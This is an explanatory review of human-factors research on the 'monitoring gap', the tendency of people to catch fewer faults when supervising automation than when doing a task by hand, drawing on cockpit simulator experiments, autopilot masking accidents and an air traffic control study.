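# Why people can monitor an automated task worse than they perform it by hand

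## What is compared and how the gap is measured

People who watch a machine do a task often catch fewer faults than people who do the same task by hand. In one flight simulation, volunteers with no pilot training caught over 75% of engine malfunctions when they checked the gauges themselves, but about 32% of the malfunctions that an automatic monitor had missed. Both figures appear in Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, a collection of US Navy research on cockpit automation. The experiments came from the Cognitive Science Laboratory at the Catholic University of America.

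This shortfall is the monitoring gap. Its usual technical name is monitoring inefficiency, as in Singh's *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (1997). The gap matters in practice because automation tends to keep the operator, such as a pilot or a chemical-plant worker, but change the job. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a change from performing a task to supervising it. According to the paper, people then lose track of what the system is doing, rely on it too heavily, grow less vigilant and perform worse. Researchers call these effects together the out-of-the-loop problem. The monitoring gap is the part of this problem measured by counting the faults people catch and miss.

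In some experiments, people monitoring the automated task do as well as people performing it by hand, or better, partly because of how the experimenter set up the comparison.

### Two roles and one task

Under manual control, the person does the task, including finding every fault. In the monitoring role, a machine does the task and the person watches for its failures. For a fair comparison, the display, the faults and the required response should be the same in both roles.

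In this research, "doing the task" can mean two different things. In some studies, the task is itself a checking task, such as reading gauges, and the automation is a second checker. The person looks at the same dials and presses the same keys in either role. In others, the task is steering, and the fault is a change in how the vehicle responds to the controls. The person either steers with a hand on the stick or watches an autopilot fly, so the two roles differ in much more than responsibility.

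Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection...*, tried to make the two roles in a steering task comparable. Five student pilots at the University of Illinois either used a control stick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. Normally the stick mostly set the cursor's speed. After a fault it mostly set the cursor's acceleration, which makes a cursor much harder to hold on target. In both roles the student squeezed a trigger to report the change. Wickens and Kessel tuned the autopilot to track about as accurately as each student did. They also let faults begin only while the cursor was close to the target, because at other times a fault could make the cursor jump visibly and reveal the change.

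Even this does not ensure that the person steering and the person watching see the same display once a fault has begun. Someone who is steering may adapt to the new behaviour of the stick, sometimes without noticing, which brings the cursor back to the target and removes the visible error. An autopilot with fixed settings does not adapt, so the error stays on the screen. But the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that industrial controllers can camouflage a failure by correcting against it until the trend is beyond control.

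### The gauge task

Gauge-reading avoids most of this trouble, and the best-known experiments on the gap use it. They run on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), software that Comstock and Arnegard wrote for NASA and described in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (1992). MATB puts several simplified cockpit jobs on one computer screen at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, moving fuel between tanks, answering radio calls and watching engine gauges. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) traces thirty years of MATB versions and lists among the benefits that non-pilots learn the jobs easily.

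The gauges are four vertical scales, each with a moving pointer. In normal running, a pointer wanders up and down, never more than one unit from the centre. At a time set in the experimenter's script, one pointer shifts and wanders around a point above or below the centre. The person has to notice this and press the key for that scale. After a correct press, the pointer returns to the centre and holds still for a second and a half, while a bar under the scale lights up yellow. If the person doesn't press the key, the fault disappears after a preset time (10 seconds in the automation experiments), and the person may never learn that it occurred. Because pointers wander in both the normal and faulty states, a pointer one unit above centre could be in either, and a single glance may not be enough to tell which.

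NASA's original program could automate the joystick and fuel tasks but not the gauges. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) used a modified version that automated the gauges. A red light means that the machine has caught a shift and the person doesn't need to press a key. A shift without the red light is an automation failure, and the person should respond as under manual control, by pressing the same key within the same 10 seconds. Reliability is the percentage of shifts that the machine catches.

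Laboratories have since modified the battery, so "the MATB" is not always quite the same task. In the US Army version that Vogl and colleagues describe, four lights that switch on replace the wandering pointers, and these take less judgment to monitor because each light is either on or off. Another version, OpenMATB, can automate every task but does not let the experimenter set how reliable the automation is, so many experiments in this field cannot be run on it without changing the software.

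### Detection rate, latency and false alarms

The detection rate under manual control is the number of faults the person reports in time, divided by the number of faults. In the monitoring role, only automation failures count: those the person reports in time, divided by all of them. Faults that the machine handles drop out of the sum. The monitoring gap is then

gap = manual detection rate − detection rate for automation failures.

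The gap for the volunteers in the opening example is about 43 percentage points. Eight experienced pilots did the same simulation, and Morrison gives their rates as about 70% by hand and 55% under automation, a gap of 15 points. A positive gap means that the person found faults less well when watching, but the person and machine together may still find more than the person alone. If the machine catches 14 of 16 faults and the person catches 32% of the other two, the pair catches about 14.6 on average, or over 91%. Someone who works alone at 75% catches 12. A system can therefore be safer despite a large gap, though it may not be if the faults the machine misses are the dangerous ones.

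Detection latency is the time from the start of a fault to the report of it. Experimenters can average it only over the faults that people caught, so the average depends on the time limit. In the gauge task, a person who would have needed 11 seconds to notice a pointer shift scores a miss, but with a 15-second limit the same person would score a slow detection. Some of the misses in a detection rate may therefore be faults that people would have noticed given more time. Wickens and Kessel chose a six-second limit for their steering task after pilot tests in which responses peaked about three seconds after a fault and had fallen to a steady background level by six.

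The third measure is the false alarm, a report of a fault when there is none. A detection rate means little without it, because a person who squeezed the trigger continually would catch every fault. Wickens and Kessel divided the fault-free parts of each run into six-second windows and calculated false alarms per window. One of their students, while steering, reported 47% of the faults but also gave a false alarm in about 27 of every 100 windows. Another reported 77% with five false alarms per 100 windows. To compare such people, the experimenters combined the two rates into one accuracy score from signal detection theory, which measures how well a person tells a signal from noise separately from how readily they say "yes". A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

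Speed and accuracy have to be considered together, as results from the same five students show. When steering or watching was their only task, their detection rates averaged 48% by hand and 69% when the autopilot flew, with false-alarm rates of about 12% and 14%. On detection rate alone, watching was better by about 21 points. But all five took longer to respond when they watched, and this delay was by far the clearest effect in the experiment. The combined accuracy score favoured watching in only three of the five. Wickens and Kessel explained the pattern with a simple model in which noisy evidence of a fault builds up over time and the person reports the fault once the evidence passes some threshold. A higher threshold makes reports more accurate but later, and the watchers seemed to be waiting for more evidence.

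Wickens and Kessel concluded that detection was generally better by hand, since the watchers were only slightly more accurate and took much longer. The study had only five participants, a very small group, though each met 30 faults in every condition. The conclusion is reasonable for an aircraft near the ground, but in a process that drifts over hours, a few seconds hardly matter and the watchers might be preferable. If a study reports only a detection rate or only a latency, readers can't tell whether people in one role saw less or merely decided later.

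### Fewer faults left to find

The comparison is difficult mainly because automation leaves the person far fewer events to report. In a ten-minute block with 16 pointer shifts, a machine that is 88% reliable catches about 14 and leaves about two for the person. The person therefore has something to report every 37 seconds or so under manual control, but only once every five minutes under automation. The pointers still shift as often, but nearly every shift comes with a red light and needs no response.

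People are bad at spotting rare signals, even without automation. Bainbridge, relying on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Some of the 43-point gap could therefore come from rarity alone, and might also appear in a person who had no automation and only two faults to find. The measure is also coarse. With two automation failures in a block, a person's detection rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so an experimenter needs many blocks or many people before an average means much.

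One remedy is to give both roles the same number of faults. Wickens and Kessel did this, with four or six faults in every run of two and a half minutes, whether the person or the autopilot was steering. Faults are then no rarer in one role than in the other, but the autopilot fails about every half minute, which is too often for real use. Such frequent faults may also change how people monitor. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

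The other remedy is to reduce the number of faults in the manual condition, so that a person without automation also meets only two in ten minutes. Any remaining gap would be due to the automation. The drawback is that this manual job is artificial, since a person who really did the work by hand would face all 16 faults. The right design depends on the question. An engineer deciding whether to automate wants to know the effect of the whole change, including the rarity of faults. A psychologist who wants to find the cause has to separate the effects of rarity and automation. The 75% and 32% are more useful for the engineer's purpose than for the psychologist's.

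The order of the conditions can also mislead. In the graph that compares pilots with non-pilots, Morrison's collection shows one manual block followed by nine automated ones, so the monitoring scores come from people who had been working for longer. Fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when the same laboratory returned volunteers to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of a later experiment, they again found far more of the faults. But returning to manual control also brings back all the faults the machine had been handling, so the recovery doesn't show whether people monitor poorly because the faults left to them are rare.

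### Early warnings and accident reports

Researchers worried about this problem before they measured it. In 1981 Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, asked in a paper on air safety whether "complacency" was a useful term for what seemed to be happening to crews in automated cockpits. Two years later Bainbridge made a more general argument, drawing mostly on process plants such as chemical works. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not. The operator therefore has to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge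 whether the results look acceptable.

Plants often made operators keep a written log to force them to look at the instruments, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also drew on Wiener's earlier work with Renwick Curry to argue that a machine that gets worse gradually is hard to monitor, and that automatic systems should fail obviously. She argued from experience and related research, and had no experiment that compared monitoring a task with performing the same task by hand.

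Pilots' own accounts were consistent with this. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which US crews report incidents, had a category for complacency, defined as self-satisfaction that can lead to non-vigilance and is based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews Debra Jones and Mica Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from that system, dated 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common error, and the reason they found most often was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason.

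The accident that writers on the subject cite most is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995. Sailing from Bermuda to Boston, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose soon after departure, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and cannot correct for wind or current. The autopilot steered by that estimate for more than a day. Several officers stood watch, and none of them noticed the error. US investigators partly blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge.

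Even in a case like this, an accident report cannot show a monitoring gap, because the gap is a difference between two rates and a report supplies neither. It starts from a fault that people missed, so it leaves out the nights when an officer noticed the wrong position and corrected it. It also has no manual comparison. Nobody knows how a crew plotting its course by hand would have done on the same voyage, and ships ran aground long before they had autopilots. Bainbridge herself wrote that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be equally poor at noticing changes in the others. A collection of incidents has the same defect. The 143 reports show that crews fail to monitor and what they were doing at the time, but not whether they would have failed less often with less automation.

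### Complacency and wrong advice

"Complacency" is better treated as one proposed explanation of the gap, although writers often use it as another word for the gap itself. It means checking the automation less than some standard requires, and so detecting faults late or missing them, but people dispute what the standard should be. A gap can exist without complacency, for instance because faults have become rare or because someone who isn't working the controls gets less information. In their 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from detection scores, because people missed more automation failures when the machine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Those scores measure what people caught, but not how often they looked at the gauges or whether they looked often enough.

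Complacency can also mean a score on a questionnaire. Gawron describes a 20-item scale on which people rate statements about everyday machines, including one about whether cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. The score measures an attitude, which may or may not lead people to miss faults.

Following a machine's wrong advice is a different error, which researchers call automation bias. For example, a decision aid names the wrong engine as the one on fire, and the pilot shuts that engine down. Because the person is acting on advice, the natural comparison is between decisions made with the advice and decisions made without it. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), researchers had typically studied automation bias separately from complacency. The two can overlap, since an operator can take the absence of an alarm as advice that all is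 well. In the gauge task, though, there is no recommendation to accept or reject. A pointer has moved, no red light has come on, and the person either presses the key within 10 seconds or does not.

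## What a person loses by no longer controlling the system

A person who leaves the steering to a machine loses the feel of the controls and the knowledge of which steering commands were just given, whereas a person who leaves the checking to a machine in the gauge task can still look at the same dials. Since the late 1960s, experiments have tested whether this loss makes people worse at detecting faults. Some found that it does, while others found that pilots detect faults better when an autopilot is flying. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kinds of fault used and in whether anyone or anything was correcting for the fault while the person tried to detect it.

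### What a person needs to detect a fault

Wickens and Kessel opened their 1977 report with an account of how people detect faults. To notice that a system has changed, a person needs an idea of how it normally behaves, including how much it varies. Psychologists call this an internal model. In steering, it is the person's estimate of how the vehicle will respond to a given movement of the control. The person also needs evidence of how the vehicle is responding now. If that response differs enough from the expected one, for long enough, the person decides that something has failed. Engineers still use this idea. *Predicting Human Detection of Changes in Controlled Element Dynamics in Manual Control* (2025) describes a computer model of a person steering, and examines whether changes can be detected from the difference between the expected and observed responses.

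Evidence of a fault builds up as a person waits, but after several seconds the person also starts to get used to the fault. Their internal model of the system shifts towards the faulty behaviour, so the difference between what they expect and what they see, which should reveal the fault, shrinks. Wickens and Kessel therefore expected people to be most accurate at some intermediate delay.

A person in control should have a more exact internal model of the system. Someone who pushes a stick to the left knows how hard they pushed and can compare that with what the cursor did. Someone watching an autopilot sees the cursor move left and often can't tell whether the autopilot or a simulated gust moved it. The watcher therefore has to accept a wider range of movements as normal, and a small change in the system can go unnoticed within that range. Kessel and Wickens pointed out in their 1978 conference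 paper *The Internal Model* that a controller who suspects a fault can also experiment by making a deliberate movement and seeing how the system responds.

People who steer by hand also get extra evidence of a fault from feeling their own movements change in response to it, for example by becoming faster. Psychologists call this sense of one's own position and movement proprioception. The stick in these experiments did not shake or push back when a fault began, so people could not feel the fault itself.

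Monitoring has advantages too. Watching is less work than steering, which leaves more attention for finding faults. The visible error also stays larger if nobody corrects it. A person who corrects it can notice the fault only by feeling how their hand moves. This is weaker evidence, because laboratory studies have shown that people tend to rely on sight when it conflicts with their sense of movement. Someone who has adapted perfectly sees a normal display, moves the stick in a slightly unusual way, and may well conclude that nothing is wrong. Wickens and Kessel cited J. D. McDonnell, who had noticed such cases in steering experiments in the 1960s, though only as anecdotes.

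Since some of these factors favour controlling the system and others favour monitoring it, Wickens and Kessel did not think their account could predict which role would be better overall. They thought it was more useful for explaining why people had done better in one role in a particular experiment.

### Faster by hand, but with more misses

In 1969, the engineer Laurence Young made an early direct comparison between steering a system and watching it. Participants had to detect sudden changes in how the system responded to its control, either in the strength of the response or in whether the control set speed or acceleration. Those watching took two to five times as long as those steering.

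That is a very large difference, but Young's watchers had an unusual handicap. Each watched a display of another person's steering. When the fault occurred, that person adapted to it and reduced the error on the screen. The watcher therefore lost both the feel of the stick and much of the visible error.

Wickens and Kessel's autopilot did not adapt, so the five students could see the error when watching it. They were still slower when watching, but they detected more of the faults. The experimenters also repeated the comparison with an easy and a hard version of a second task, in which students used their other hand to keep an unstable cursor in the middle of a separate display. The rates below are averages across the five students, with false alarms counted per six-second window without a fault.

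| Second task | Detection rate, steering | Detection rate, watching | False alarms, steering | False alarms, watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 69% | 12% | 14% |
| Easy | 40% | 64% | 12% | 13% |
| Hard | 35% | 52% | 11% | 18% |

Later writers have often cited this experiment as evidence that people detect failures better when they are in control. Micalizzi (1981), in a thesis from the same university, *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, cites the 1979 journal version and says that controllers were both more accurate and faster. The figures in the 1977 report support only the claim about speed. People noticed faults sooner when steering, but on average the watchers found more faults in every condition. The watchers gave clearly more false alarms only with the hard second task.

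The recordings of each run suggest why. Wickens and Kessel averaged the tracking error and the speed of the stick over the seconds after each fault. When the students were watching, the error rose more after faults they detected than after ones they missed, so they were evidently relying on what they saw. When they were steering, the error rose less and the stick moved faster, which shows that they were already adapting. Faster stick movement soon after a fault correlated modestly with quicker reports.

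The timing also differed: students who were steering made a large share of their detections in the first second or two, after which the rate dropped sharply, while detections built up steadily when they watched. Wickens and Kessel concluded that steering gives a short burst of good evidence through the hand, which fades, perhaps because people soon forget how the steering normally felt. After that, the controller has only the visible error, which their own corrections have made smaller. A controller who misses the early signs is then worse off than a watcher, who still sees the full error on the screen. This explanation would account for both the speed and the misses, but it relies on weak correlations in five people. Moving the stick also moves the cursor, so students could have been responding to unusual cursor movements they saw rather than to the feel of the stick.

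The second task reduced detection by about the same amount in both roles. A conference version of the study, *The effects of participatory mode and task workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977), had three participants and reported that the advantage of manual control grew as the second task became more demanding. With five participants, the advantage no longer grew, which shows how much the finer details of these results depended on one or two people.

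### People who had steered first were better watchers

Wickens and Kessel suspected that their design had concealed part of the effect. The same students alternated between steering and watching, so while watching they could still use anything they had learned about the system by steering. If the internal model mattered, the difference should be larger between separate groups, one that steered and one that watched.

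Kessel and Wickens tested this with 18 students in three groups, and published the experiment in full as *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982). One group steered for three days and then watched for three days. Another group did the reverse, and a control group watched on all six days. In each three-day block, the first day was for training. On each of the other two days, each student met about 75 faults, two thirds of them while also doing the second tracking task.

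In the first three days, the students who steered detected faults both faster and more accurately than those who watched. To compare the result with the earlier experiment, Kessel and Wickens combined the two measures into one score, ten times the accuracy score minus the average latency in seconds. The weighting is arbitrary, but here it does not affect which role scores higher. The advantage of steering was about five times as large as in the mixed design. The watchers did no worse than before, so the whole increase came from better fault detection by those who steered. Kessel and Wickens suggested that people who alternate between the roles carry over the habit of relying on their eyes, and so neglect what they could feel through their hand. The claim that controllers are both faster and more accurate is correct for this experiment, though not for the 1977 one.

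In the second three days, students who had switched from steering to watching were better at watching than beginners. Extra practice alone did not explain this, because the control group gained nothing from its first three days of watching. Students who had switched from watching to steering seemed to start with an advantage over beginners, but it was gone by the second test day and was not statistically reliable overall.

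People who never control a system therefore miss out on knowledge that would have helped them monitor it. But in the second half of the experiment, the watchers had already spent three days steering, and the people who were now steering still detected faults better. The difference was smaller than in the first half but still reliable, so having control at that moment also helped, beyond what people had learned earlier. With six students in each group, the sizes of these two effects are uncertain.

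### Testing whether people use the feel of the stick

Proprioception was the obvious explanation for that remaining advantage, and the two researchers tested it in different ways. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes an experiment in which participants used a joystick with either 520 grams of resistance or none. Removing the resistance did not make participants worse at detecting faults, as it should have if they relied on the feel of the stick.

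This result weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a person moving a stick with no resistance can still sense where their hand is and how fast it is moving. The result rules out only the idea that people need to feel force. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that controllers do better because they know what they intended the cursor to do, whatever their hand feels.

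If steering and watching depend on different kinds of evidence, different second tasks should disrupt them. Wickens and Kessel tested this in a later study, in 1980. Gawron reports that mental arithmetic made watchers worse at detecting faults, but a second tracking task did not. For people who were steering, the tracking task was the one that impaired detection. Wickens and Kessel concluded that people who are steering detect faults with the same mental resources they use to make movements, while watchers depend on perception and thought. On this view, automation shifts the mental load to different resources and may not reduce it.

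Micalizzi's results for people who only watched are consistent with this. Participants looked for failures while doing a memory task that the experimenter could make harder either to perceive or to respond to. The perceptual load competed with failure detection, but there was no sign that the response load did. In the 1977 experiment, however, the second tracking task reduced detection for watchers as well. Wickens and Kessel attributed this to the extra display the students had to look at. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that a "movement" task can interfere visually, which makes this sort of test harder to interpret. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that controllers use information from their own movements, but weaker evidence that they get it specifically through the muscles.

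### Landings in which watching was better

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, reached the opposite conclusion with professional pilots. Their study was meant to address a disagreement between Young, who had found monitors worse than controllers, and a 1968 study by Vreuls and colleagues, which had found them better. The MIT laboratory where the work began had built a fixed cockpit simulator that flew like a DC-8, a large jet airliner. Curry described the disagreement and the simulator in *Investigation of Pilot's Role and Display Requirements in Automatic Landings*, a progress report for 1973–74.

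Fifteen pilots flew simulated landings with no outside visibility. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways movement, its vertical movement, both, or neither. On some approaches, a failure made the aircraft drift gradually off its path, either sideways or vertically. The pilots noticed these failures significantly faster in a direction the autopilot was controlling than in one they were flying themselves. According to Gawron, they missed failures only in the direction they were flying by hand.

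Curry's report describes a planned side task for measuring workload, which used two small red lights at the edge of the pilot's vision. One of them would come on at random moments, and the pilot would have two seconds to turn it off with a thumb switch. Pilots who are busy flying respond to the lights more slowly or miss them. The abstract of the 1977 paper states that workload was lowest when the pilot was only monitoring and highest when the pilot was flying. Gawron's review incorrectly reports the reverse, that workload rose as more of the flight became automatic.

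Wickens and Kessel argued that the landing study's results differed from their own because the faults were of a different kind. In their experiment and in Young's, a fault changed how the system responded to the control, so a person steering by hand had to steer differently and could notice the change. In the landing study, the aircraft moved off course but responded to the controls as before. Flying by hand gave the pilot no extra clue, because pilots correct sideways drift on every gusty approach.

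People who only monitor a system depend much more on whether a fault produces a visible deviation. In the study by Vreuls and colleagues, which Gawron also reviews, pilots on simulated approaches missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot slowly steered the aircraft off its path, and 39 of 216 in which it stopped controlling the aircraft. An autopilot that stops does not push the aircraft anywhere, so there may be little to see at first. Without a warning light, the pilots took an average of about 16 seconds to detect that the autopilot had stopped and about 7 seconds to detect a slow drift.

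Ephrath and Young (1981) later asked, in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, whether a person should be an active part of the control loop or supervise an automatic one. Other researchers cite their chapter as finding that people controlling by hand were quicker to notice changed behaviour in a simple tracking task, but that monitors were quicker to notice a large jet leaving its path.

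### Rouse's explanation of the conflict

In the same year the engineer William Rouse, whom Gawron quotes, suggested a way to reconcile the results. He thought that controlling a system helps a person detect its failures if controlling provides cues that directly reveal them and the workload is low enough for the person to use those cues. Otherwise, controlling is just another task that takes attention away from looking for failures. Micalizzi summarises a more detailed proposal that Curry and Ephrath had already made in 1976. They expected people who only monitor to detect failures faster than people who steer when steering requires close attention to the displays, when the person steering is slow to adapt, or when noise obscures the difference between the expected and actual response.

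Rouse's suggestion fits the main results. The people in control were faster in the Illinois experiments, where the fault changed the steering and the basic task was simple enough to leave attention free. The monitors did better in the landing study, where the fault left the steering as it was and flying a large jet by hand through gusts without outside visibility was hard work.

The workload explanation fits some of the details less well. If high workload cancels the benefit of control, the second task in the 1977 experiment should have reduced the controllers' speed advantage, but it did not. Ephrath and Curry also separated the effects of workload and of who was flying, and found that who was flying had the larger effect. Being busy therefore does not fully explain why their pilots were slower to notice failures in a direction they flew by hand. The pilots may have steered against the drift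 and made it harder to see, in which case they were slower mainly because the evidence was hidden, not because they were paying less attention.

The suggestion is also hard to prove wrong. Rouse called it a conjecture and gave no way to measure in advance how useful a cue is or how much workload is too much, so almost any result can be explained afterward by missing cues or excessive workload. A better test would give the same pilots two faults in the same aircraft, only one of which a monitor could find on the instruments.

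### An engine failure and a build-up of ice

A recent experiment at Delft University of Technology came close to this. For *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), 20 licensed commercial pilots flew a moving simulator that behaved like a small twin-engined propeller aircraft. Each pilot met two gradual problems, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. The researchers told the pilots that the experiment was about the simulator's realism, and asked them to talk as if to a co-pilot and mention anything odd. They also mixed in flights with no fault or a different one, to make the problems harder to recognise.

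In one scenario the left engine lost all its power over a minute. The aircraft tended to roll and turn to the left, which a pilot flying by hand had to counteract. The manifold pressure gauge in the cockpit also showed the loss within seconds. In the other scenario ice built up and made the elevator, the surface that raises and lowers the nose, less effective. The nose tended to rise, and no instrument showed the problem directly. With the autopilot on, the main sign was that the control column moved slowly forward as the autopilot pushed the nose down.

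The average time to detect the engine failure was about the same on autopilot (20.4 seconds) as when flying by hand (20.8 seconds). The ice took longer to detect on autopilot, an average of 77.7 seconds compared with 69.8 by hand, but that difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

The averages probably understate the difference between flying on autopilot and flying by hand when ice built up. After about 92 seconds the column had reached its forward limit and the aircraft began to stall (its wings lost lift), which no pilot could overlook. A pilot who might have gone another five minutes without noticing the problem therefore scored little more than 90 seconds. The number of pilots who noticed nothing until the stall is more informative. It was eight of the 20 on autopilot and two of the 20 flying by hand. These numbers are small, but in a real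 aircraft a pilot who notices the problem at 85 seconds is in a much better position than one who learns of it from a stall.

The pilots' own accounts show why, on average, they detected the engine failure as well with the autopilot on as they did by hand. They had different evidence in the two roles. With the autopilot on, 13 of them first noticed the pressure gauge and five the falling airspeed. By hand, 13 first noticed the aircraft's motion or the need to correct it, and seven noticed the gauge. Van den Eijkel and colleagues suggest that the autopilot left the pilots more attention for the instruments. The two roles also differed less than they might seem to, because the autopilot did not control the throttle. Pilots using it still had to manage the speed themselves, and a falling speed was one sign of the fault.

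These results broadly support Rouse. Being in control brought no advantage when the instruments showed the problem, but probably brought some when they did not. The results fit less well with Gawron's own summary, in which monitoring is better for complex tasks such as flying and manual control is better for simple tracking, because these pilots were flying an aircraft and did at least as well by hand as when monitoring.

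During the experiment's icing flights, some of the pilots flying by hand tested their suspicions by briefly ceasing to push on the column to see what the aircraft would do. However, one pilot's comment suggests that controllers don't always have the steadier internal model. Van den Eijkel's (2023) thesis on the same experiment, *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, reports that this pilot found the flight on autopilot extremely stable, which made the small forward movement of the column seem strange. An autopilot that flies more smoothly than a person may give the monitor a clearer picture of normal flight, if the monitor can see or feel what the autopilot is doing.

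### How a correction hides a fault

An autopilot compares the aircraft's path with the path it should follow and moves the controls to remove the difference. If an engine fails and the aircraft starts to roll, the autopilot steers the other way, just as it would in a gust, and the wings stay almost level. This can hide the fault from the pilot, an effect researchers call masking. The fault is still there and may be getting worse, but the sign of it is now how far the autopilot has to move the controls, and the pilot may not be looking at that.

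The autopilot in the 1977 experiment also corrected errors, but it left the fault visible. Its corrections suited a cursor that behaved normally, so the autopilot tracked badly once the cursor began to respond differently. An autopilot can hide a steady push in one direction much better, because it only has to push steadily the other way.

Masking is dangerous because it ends suddenly. The autopilot may reach the limit of what it can correct, or the pilot may switch it off without knowing how much it was correcting. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet toward Los Angeles when one engine lost power. As van den Eijkel recounts, the crew knew about the engine and tried to restart it, but the autopilot was holding the wings level while the speed fell. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled onto its back and dropped 30,000 feet before the crew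 regained control. US investigators wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. They also blamed fatigue and over-reliance on the autopilot. Van den Eijkel suggests that a crew member steering by hand might have said aloud that they had to keep correcting more, and wondered why.

An autopilot's correction can also mislead a crew. In January 2021 a Boeing 737 of the Indonesian airline Sriwijaya Air was climbing in a right turn after leaving Jakarta when the thrust of its left engine fell. The autopilot steered further and further to the right but could not hold the turn, and the aircraft slowly rolled left. By the time an alarm warned of excessive bank, the control wheel was turned fully to the right. The crew apparently took this to mean that the aircraft was banking right, and the pilot steered left, further into the roll. Everyone on board died. The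 position of the wheel showed the autopilot's correction, but someone who had not been following it could easily misread it.

In US guidance, aviation authorities ask aircraft manufacturers to consider whether an autopilot could mask a hazard or delay the crew's response. In guidance for smaller aircraft, they advise pilots to consider switching off the autopilot when ice is visible, because the autopilot may hide changes the pilots would otherwise feel. Van den Eijkel complains that neither document explains to pilots what these changes would be, or how to look for them if the autopilot stays on.

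Flying by hand is not a complete remedy, because people can mask faults too. Two of the Delft pilots flew the icing scenario manually and still noticed nothing until the stall. They had apparently been pushing the nose down or adjusting the trim, the setting that holds the nose at a chosen angle, without noticing that they were doing it more and more. Wickens and Kessel had described this situation, in which a good correction keeps the display normal and the person pays no attention to the hand making it. A slow fault is especially easy to mask this way because no single correction is large enough to seem unusual.

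### Keeping a hand on the column

The control column in the Delft simulator was back-driven, so it moved whenever the autopilot steered. Most current aircraft have such controls, according to van den Eijkel and colleagues, but newer models are moving to electronic controls that stay still when the autopilot is flying. In the icing scenario, all 12 pilots who noticed the problem before the stall while flying on autopilot did so from the column's movement, a cue they would not have had if the column had stayed still.

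Having a moving column in front of them was not enough to alert many of the pilots. During the automated icing flight, the column moved all the way forward, yet six of the seven pilots who did not have their hands on it noticed nothing before the stall, compared with two of the thirteen who did. The median detection time was 69 seconds with hands on and 92 seconds without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). The 69 seconds is close to the 74-second median when pilots flew with the same problem by hand, so resting a hand on a moving column may recover much of what pilots lose by not flying.

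However, the pilots chose whether to hold the column. Those who did may have been more careful in general, and might have noticed sooner anyway. The researchers also didn't test a column that stays still, so the experiment doesn't show directly how much a moving one helps. A moving column didn't help with every fault, either. It also turned during the engine failure, and more than half of the pilots had their hands on it, but none of them named it as the first sign. They had already noticed the failure from the pressure gauge, the airspeed or the motion of the aircraft.

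Most of the pilots were unfamiliar with the cockpit, which probably made odd behaviour harder to recognise, but being in a simulator probably made them more alert than usual. A real airliner would also have warned the pilots about some of these conditions. The results apply best to slow problems that set off no alarm.

Losing the feel of the controls can't explain the gap in the gauge task, which involves no steering in either role. Masking can't explain it either, because when the automatic monitor misses a shift, it leaves the pointer visibly off centre for the full 10 seconds. People who miss the shift have all the evidence in front of them, but they are also tracking a target and managing fuel.

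## How other tasks draw attention away from the automated one

People in the gauge task do much better at catching pointer shifts when watching the gauges is their only job, which suggests that they miss shifts partly because their other tasks keep them busy. But that can't be the whole explanation, because people who check the gauges by hand have the same other work and still catch most of the shifts.

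### Watching as the only job

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested whether people search less carefully for possible collisions once a computer points most of them out. Forty students with no air traffic training watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each labeled with its altitude and speed. The students' main job was to find any two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude. Nothing flashed when this happened, so they had to keep comparing numbers. If they did not find the pair within 90 seconds, the altitude changed back and it counted as a miss. They also had to report when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was more obvious.

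Half of the students worked unaided. The other half had a computer aid that displayed a message when it found two aircraft at the same altitude. Each student was shown 24 such pairs. The aid missed two of them, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and one near the end. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that the aided students would come to depend on the aid, and would be slower to find these two pairs, and more likely to miss them, than the unaided students. They expected the difference to be larger for the pair near the end.

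| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Early pair: students who found it | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Early pair: average time to find it | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Late pair: students who found it | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Late pair: average time to find it | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

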